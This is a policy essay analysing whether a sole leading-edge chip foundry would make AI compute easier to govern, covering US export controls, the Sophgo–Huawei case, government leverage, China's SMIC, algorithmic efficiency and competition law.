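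The lead times and prices of 2026 support Thompson's claim that TSMC had built too little. But a supplier with strong rivals could also have misjudged demand in 2023, so the shortage alone doesn't show that weak competition caused it. Spending in 2026 can't settle the question yet, because Wei expected it to add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027.

The better test will come in 2028 and 2029, when the new plants should be in production. If waits fall to a few months and prices stop rising, TSMC's investment will have been enough, even without a strong rival. If buyers are still waiting a year while TSMC's margins stay near 66%, Thompson's explanation will look much stronger. A slump in AI demand would also shorten waits, so shorter waits would be evidence that TSMC had invested enough only if AI companies were still expanding.

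### What a second foundry cannot fix

A second foundry would need EUV machines from ASML, and TSMC already describes the supply of chipmaking equipment as tight. If ASML can't make more machines quickly, selling some to a rival would leave fewer for TSMC. If, for example, TSMC got 80 good chips from the wafers that one machine processes in an hour and a rival got 60, moving 10 of every 100 machines from TSMC to the rival would reduce the world's output by 2.5%. In the longer run, extra orders could persuade ASML to expand, and the rival's yields could improve.

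Packaging and high-bandwidth memory can also limit the supply of accelerators. If either is a tighter limit than logic wafers, a rival's extra wafers will not raise output.

Packaging was still in short supply in July 2026, according to a summary of TSMC's earnings call in Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). TSMC said competitors entering packaging would help its wafer business. While the shortage lasts, Intel could do more for AI companies by packaging TSMC's chips than by making its own.

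## What a single supplier would mean for governing AI

Governments can limit or monitor AI development partly through the companies that make the chips. Going from three leading-edge makers to one would simplify some controls, especially a cap on output. It would add little to the most common control (refusing orders from restricted customers), because US rules already bind TSMC, Samsung and Intel. It would also make the US government more dependent on the company it was trying to regulate. A dominant, well-run foundry can still be fooled, as TSMC was when it made chips that reached the blacklisted Chinese company Huawei.

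### The case for governing AI through chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give the standard version of the argument. In simplified form it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training and running the most capable AI systems takes many advanced chips.
2. Governments can count these chips and withhold them.
3. Only a few companies can make them.
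4. Whoever controls those companies can therefore shape who develops advanced AI, how fast and on what terms.

The second premise is that chips differ from data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI. Anyone with a dataset or code can copy it at almost no cost, and nobody can tell how many copies exist. A chip can be in only one place at a time, and thousands of them in one building use enough electricity to attract attention. Sastry and colleagues think governments could use these properties to see who has computing power, steer it toward some uses, and enforce rules by denying access to it.

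For governing AI through chips, it matters whose laws the chipmakers obey as well as how many chipmakers there are. In *Weaponized interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) studied how states exploit the hubs of global networks such as the SWIFT financial messaging system and the internet. A state can collect information that passes through a hub or cut an adversary off from it, which they call the "chokepoint effect". They argue that a state can do either only if it has legal authority over the hub and suitable institutions at home. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the result as a bargaining advantage over others in the network.

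### How US rules reach foreign foundries

TSMC makes most of its chips in Taiwan, yet it needs American permission to ship some of them. Under the foreign direct product rule, US export controls cover certain chips made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Every leading-edge fab uses American machines, so the rule reaches practically all AI accelerators. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces it and the other export rules. Foreign companies in other industries can also be penalized for breaking these rules. *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales* (Morales, 2026) describes a German company's penalty for selling controlled goods and software to Huawei.

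A foundry can't always tell which chips the rules cover. It has the chip's layout, but it may not know how the finished product will perform or who will use it. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that foundries had struggled to detect customers who misstated a chip's performance.

In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reversed the burden of proof. Foundries must now presume that a logic chip made on a 16-nanometer-class or newer process is a restricted data center chip. The original rule gave them three ways to overcome the presumption:

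- BIS has approved the chip's designer, or the designer meets the conditions for temporary authorization.
- The foundry packages the chip outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that it is below a size limit.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved attests to the same thing.

The size limit is 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. Most phone processors fall below these limits, while Nvidia's Blackwell has 208 billion transistors. Designers with temporary authorization must also give the foundry information about their customers, which the foundry passes to BIS, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

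On November 19, 2026, BIS narrowed these exceptions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the available routes now depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based. This mainly affects Chinese designers. *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, cites two unnamed sources as saying that TSMC had halted affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometers and below for customers without a US license. These customers can generally still order 28- and 40-nanometer chips, but not with high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging.

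| US rule | Effect on foundries | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign direct product rule for AI chips | Extends US controls to chips made abroad | In force worldwide |
| Foundry due-diligence rule | Makes foundries presume that advanced chips are restricted | In force, with fewer exceptions since November 19 |
| Approved-designer system | Clears the chips of vetted designers | Designers have until December 31 to apply |
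| Affiliates rule | Extends US blacklists to companies at least 50% owned by listed ones | Suspended |
| Remote-access rule | Requires a license for chips going to data centers that supply much computing power to Chinese companies | In force since November 19; open for comment until January 19, 2027 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Would have required licenses for AI chips worldwide | Never enforced; formally rescinded on November 19 |

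The deadline for designers comes from an April notice by BIS (2026). Morgan Lewis' *BIS Adopts ‘50% Rule’* (2025) describes the affiliates rule, which BIS (2025) suspended until November 9, 2026. BIS has since extended the suspension, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges*.

### What a foundry can be made to do

The table lists five ways to use a foundry as a point of control, and how much each would gain if only one leading-edge maker remained.

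| Control | How it works | What one maker instead of three would add |
|---|---|---|
| Screen customers | The foundry checks who designed a chip, who owns the designer and who will use the chip | Some: a rejected customer has nowhere else to go |
| Report production | The foundry tells a regulator how many chips it made and for whom | Very little: a regulator can add up three reports |
| Refuse orders | The foundry turns away customers or designs that break the rules | Little, as long as all three makers obey the same rules |
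| Require security features | The foundry makes an accelerator only if the design includes, say, a circuit that reports its location | Some: one company checks every design |
| Cap output | A regulator limits how many accelerators the foundry makes | A lot: no rival can fill the gap |

The gain in screening is smaller than it looks. Suppose each foundry catches a front company nine times in ten. If the front company tries three foundries, and each one judges it independently, its chance of getting through somewhere is:

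1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

At a single foundry the chance is 10%, but only if the front company tries once. Three attempts under different names would bring the chance back to 27%. Foundries that shared the names and designs they had rejected would therefore get much of the benefit of a single supplier. A sole supplier would still have the advantage of not losing business to a less careful competitor.

Security features depend more on chip designers than on foundries, since designers such as Nvidia would have to build them into their products. A foundry could check each layout for a required security circuit and refuse designs without it. But if every accelerator used the same circuit, an attacker who found a flaw in it might be able to disable or unlock them all.

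Having a single supplier would matter most if governments wanted to cap output. If a government capped TSMC's accelerator production while Samsung had a good alternative, buyers would go to Samsung. TSMC, Samsung and Intel couldn't agree on a limit themselves, because competition law normally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output. Governments would have to impose the limit on all three, which might require agreement between the US, Taiwan and South Korea.

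US rules already include a quantity limit, but it applies to exporters rather than foundries. In January 2026, BIS began considering license applications case by case for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips (BIS 2026). Exporters had to certify that the sales would not divert foundry capacity from American buyers. Shipments of a product to China and Macau could be at most half of those to US customers, according to the Federal Register.

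Controls at the foundry also stop applying once the chips leave it. A Chinese company can rent accelerators in another country's data center without owning them. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes part of this gap by requiring a license for chips when the exporter knows they will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's computing power, which is roughly 760 Nvidia H100s. Having one foundry instead of three would not make it easier to detect who rents these chips.

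### Sophgo and Huawei

TSMC's dealings with Huawei offer some evidence of how well a dominant foundry screens its customers. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of US restrictions, but in October 2024 analysts at TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI accelerator and found a chip made by TSMC. TSMC had made matching chips for Sophgo, a Chinese designer. It then stopped shipments to Sophgo and alerted the US government. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

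The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026), a release about a letter from its chairman, John Moolenaar, describes Sophgo as a front company through which Huawei obtained "millions" of Ascend processor dies in 2023 and 2024. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies, so even two million would make a million processors. In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. At that rate, TSMC had unintentionally supplied Huawei with enough dies for five years of production, though others considered Kessler's estimate too low.

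TSMC was probably in a better position to notice than any other foundry. It had made an Ascend processor before 2020, so its engineers could have compared the two designs. US rules from October 2023 also gave foundries new warning signs to look for and additional checks to make, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Some of the dies may have been made before those rules, but production continued into 2024.

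The Huawei case is strong evidence that having one capable supplier is not enough to control who gets advanced chips. TSMC already made almost all advanced AI chips, and Huawei got its dies because TSMC didn't know who the real customer was, not by exploiting competition between foundries. Analysts outside both TSMC and the US government found the dies, which suggests that independent checks matter more than the number of foundries. Concentration did help analysts trace the source, since very few companies could have made such a chip.

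The government's response also had gaps. BIS issued the due-diligence rule in January 2025, the same day *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2025) announced that BIS had added Chinese and Singaporean entities, including Sophgo, to its blacklist. Four months later, BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate rule that had absorbed some of the same requirements. Moolenaar wrote that this left it unclear whether a foundry could ship unpackaged advanced dies to unapproved designers outside China without doing the checks. Many chip companies assumed they still had to do them, but the doubt lasted about 18 months, until the November 2026 rule. Having only one foundry would not have removed it.

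Some Chinese designers kept access to TSMC's 7-nanometer process until November 19, 2026, according to a source quoted by The Straits Times, though Reuters could not verify how the arrangement worked. TSMC now has to check its customers' major shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes, which should make another case like Sophgo's harder to hide.

### Who would hold the leverage

The US government has the most leverage over TSMC in 2026. The foreign direct product rule gives it legal authority, American companies supply essential machines, and North American customers provide most of TSMC's revenue. The promised chip tariff adds pressure. TSMC's quick response to the November rule is good evidence that this leverage is effective.

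If TSMC became the sole producer of leading-edge logic chips, the United States would lose Intel as the only leading-edge maker with its headquarters and main fabs in the country. Washington would then depend on a foreign company that brings its newest processes to Arizona years after introducing them in Taiwan.

Taiwan's government has direct authority over the people and fabs that TSMC depends on most. It can block investments abroad, already limits which processes TSMC may take overseas, and has its own export controls. In June 2025 it added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted customers. Three months later it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa in a diplomatic dispute, then suspended them within days. Taiwan relies on the United States for weapons and political support, so it would find it very hard to use these powers against American wishes.

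The Dutch government decides whether ASML may export its most advanced lithography machines, and ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. These export controls are powerful but slow, because withholding a machine affects how many chips a fab can make years later. They also don't determine which AI company gets the chips. The US government has influence over Dutch decisions because ASML's machines contain American parts, but it still wants the Dutch to act themselves. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would direct US agencies to seek countrywide controls on key chipmaking equipment from allied governments.

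TSMC has little formal authority but decides which customers get scarce wafers. A government can order TSMC to refuse a customer, but would struggle to judge whether TSMC had given another customer a fair place in the queue. As sole supplier, TSMC would also have more bargaining power with every government that needed its chips. A monopoly would therefore probably strengthen TSMC and Taipei relative to Washington.

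### When the regulator needs the regulated

A threat to penalize a foundry works only if the government is willing to carry it out. The most severe penalty Washington could impose would be to cut off the foundry's access to American machines, parts and software. Doing this to TSMC would eventually stop production of accelerators for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and AMD. The harm to American AI companies would be so great that TSMC could reasonably doubt Washington would do it.

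Fines are a more credible threat than suspension, but a weaker deterrent. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more over the chips found in Huawei's accelerator. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue, TSMC takes in $1 billion about every two days. The US could also restrict one plant or prosecute individual managers. If there were three comparable makers, it could suspend the worst offender and let customers move to the others, but with only one, it would have to choose penalties that kept the fabs running.

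Dependence also gives the US a reason to be lenient with TSMC before anything goes wrong. Officials who want more chips for American companies may hesitate to impose checks that slow production or to accept a cap on output. The certification in the January 2026 rule shows how much they already worry about foundry capacity.

TSMC depends on the United States too, because it could not easily replace its American customers or equipment. This mutual dependence works well for getting TSMC to follow rules that cost it little, such as refusing Chinese customers during a shortage, when other buyers will take the wafers. It would be much less reliable for a rule that cost TSMC a large part of its sales, so TSMC's compliance in November 2026 is weak evidence that it would accept a strict cap.

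### Whether three makers are already few enough

The three leading-edge makers are all based in the United States or in places that rely on it for security. ASML is already a single point of control upstream of them. On this view, a government that can regulate one foundry can regulate three, so a monopoly would make regulation hardly any easier.

Events in November 2026 support this. Within days, one US rule affected two competing foundries in two countries. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that both TSMC and Samsung had told Chinese customers they were pausing some shipments, though the extent of the pause was unclear. It named Baidu's chip unit, Kunlun, and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, as Samsung customers.

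The objection is weaker for controls that go beyond excluding China. South Korea might refuse to limit Samsung's total output, for example, because it would see the limit as a favor to TSMC. Controlling ASML is no substitute for controlling a foundry here either, since the same EUV machine can make phone chips or accelerators. With a sole foundry, there would be one fewer government to persuade and only one set of production records. That would be a real gain for a strict international agreement, but such an agreement lacks the necessary political support today.

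### China's separate supply

Even if Samsung and Intel both quit, TSMC would be the sole supplier only outside China. SMIC makes AI chips for Huawei without EUV machines and has no reason to obey American rules. Its newest process, N+3, improves on its earlier 7-nanometer technology but is still much less dense than Intel's 18A.

Neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes its yield or output, and the best-known estimates are more than a year old. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that close to 40% of Huawei's latest AI chips worked, up from about 20% a year earlier. If the die measured 6 cm², the Poisson model would give a defect density of 0.15 per cm². That would be very good for a process that needs so many exposures, so the 40% probably includes chips sold with faulty parts switched off. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies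 in 2026, though that total may have included dies from its stockpile.

SMIC therefore limits what anyone could achieve by controlling TSMC. Export controls can keep Chinese developers behind in the number and quality of their chips, but a worldwide cap on AI computing power would need Beijing's agreement. The controls also send Chinese designers' orders to SMIC, and those orders help pay for its next process. Farrell and Newman warned that states can overuse chokepoints and that the targets will respond.

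SMIC would be outside American control whether there were one foundry outside China or three, so its progress does little to settle which would be easier to govern. But SMIC does limit governments' ability to withhold chips, and that ability shrinks as SMIC improves.

### Better algorithms

If developers need less computing power each year for the same result, control over chips loses some of its value. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

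A training run of that size needs few wafers. An H100 that completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would do about 3 × 10²¹ in 90 days, so 10²⁶ operations would take around 32,000 of them. At the earlier cost example's yield of about 41 good large chips per wafer, TSMC could make all 32,000 from fewer than 800 wafers, and a single large fab can process 20,000 or more wafers a month. A cap on TSMC's total output would have to be extremely tight to prevent such a run, so deciding which customers get the chips would matter far more.

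Efficiency gains also put a time limit on denial. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If a developer has R times less computing power than it needs for some capability, and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, it has to wait:

years = ln(R) / ln(g)

If g is 6, a developer with a tenth of the necessary computing power reaches that capability in 1.3 years, and one with a hundredth reaches it in 2.6 years. This assumes that the developer learns about the improvements as quickly as everyone else.

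Chip controls are therefore better at delaying a rival's access to a capability than at denying it permanently. They can still preserve a gap at the frontier, because developers with more chips benefit from the same algorithmic improvements. Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it for experiments as well as for the final training run. Developers also need chips to serve millions of users. Advanced AI still requires many chips, but a government can't count on a fixed threshold to correspond to the same level of capability for long.

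### The danger of abuse

The leverage that could stop a dangerous AI project could also be used against a competitor, a critic or a small country. Sastry and colleagues warned that governing computing power could threaten privacy and concentrate power. They recommended exempting small-scale computing from controls, reviewing the controls regularly and giving those affected procedural protections.

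Decisions about access already affect many companies that aren't blacklisted. The US list of approved chip designers includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and the Taiwanese companies MediaTek and Realtek, according to The Straits Times. A start-up that isn't on the list must qualify another way before a foundry can treat it like those companies. The November rule also requires licenses for AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for American companies that meet reporting requirements. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting other officials.

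US policy has also changed often. The government issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 and dropped it in May. It relaxed its policy on some sales to China in January 2026, then tightened several controls in November. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the November rule, according to BIS (2026), although the Commerce Department issued it. An AI developer planning a data center several years ahead can't easily predict who will make these decisions or what they will want.

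Rival foundries would protect AI developers from abuse by TSMC much better than from abuse by the US government. If TSMC favored one AI company, or punished another for testing Intel's process, a capable second foundry could supply the company that lost out. If the US government blocked a developer, its rules would also bind Samsung and Intel. Keeping three makers is therefore only a partial safeguard, and it helps against a government mainly when the makers' home countries are willing to disagree.

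### What competition law could do

American law allows a company to gain a monopoly by making a better product and to charge high prices afterwards. The company breaks the law if it gains or keeps its monopoly by unfairly excluding rivals, for example by requiring customers not to use another foundry. Courts rarely order a monopolist to sell to a particular buyer.

European law goes further by prohibiting dominant companies from abusing their position, which can include charging unfair prices or giving some customers worse terms than others in the same situation. Abuse is hard to prove during a genuine shortage, when every buyer wants more than it can get. In 2017, a year before it left the leading edge, GlobalFoundries complained to the European Commission that TSMC used loyalty rebates and penalties to keep customers from switching. TSMC denied wrongdoing, and no public charges followed.

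Merger rules could stop TSMC from buying Intel's fabs, but no competition authority can make Intel or Samsung develop another node. Breaking up TSMC would be risky, because its plants depend on the same research engineers in Taiwan. A more practical remedy would be to require TSMC to publish how it allocates scarce wafers and let an outside auditor check its records. Customers would accept this more readily if the auditor kept their product plans secret.

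Competition law would do little for a developer that TSMC refused to supply because of an export rule, since TSMC would be obeying the government. American courts have limited power to help, because Congress exempted export controls from most judicial review of agency decisions. Developers would need protection within the export-control system, such as published criteria, deadlines for license decisions and an appeal to someone other than the officials who denied the license.
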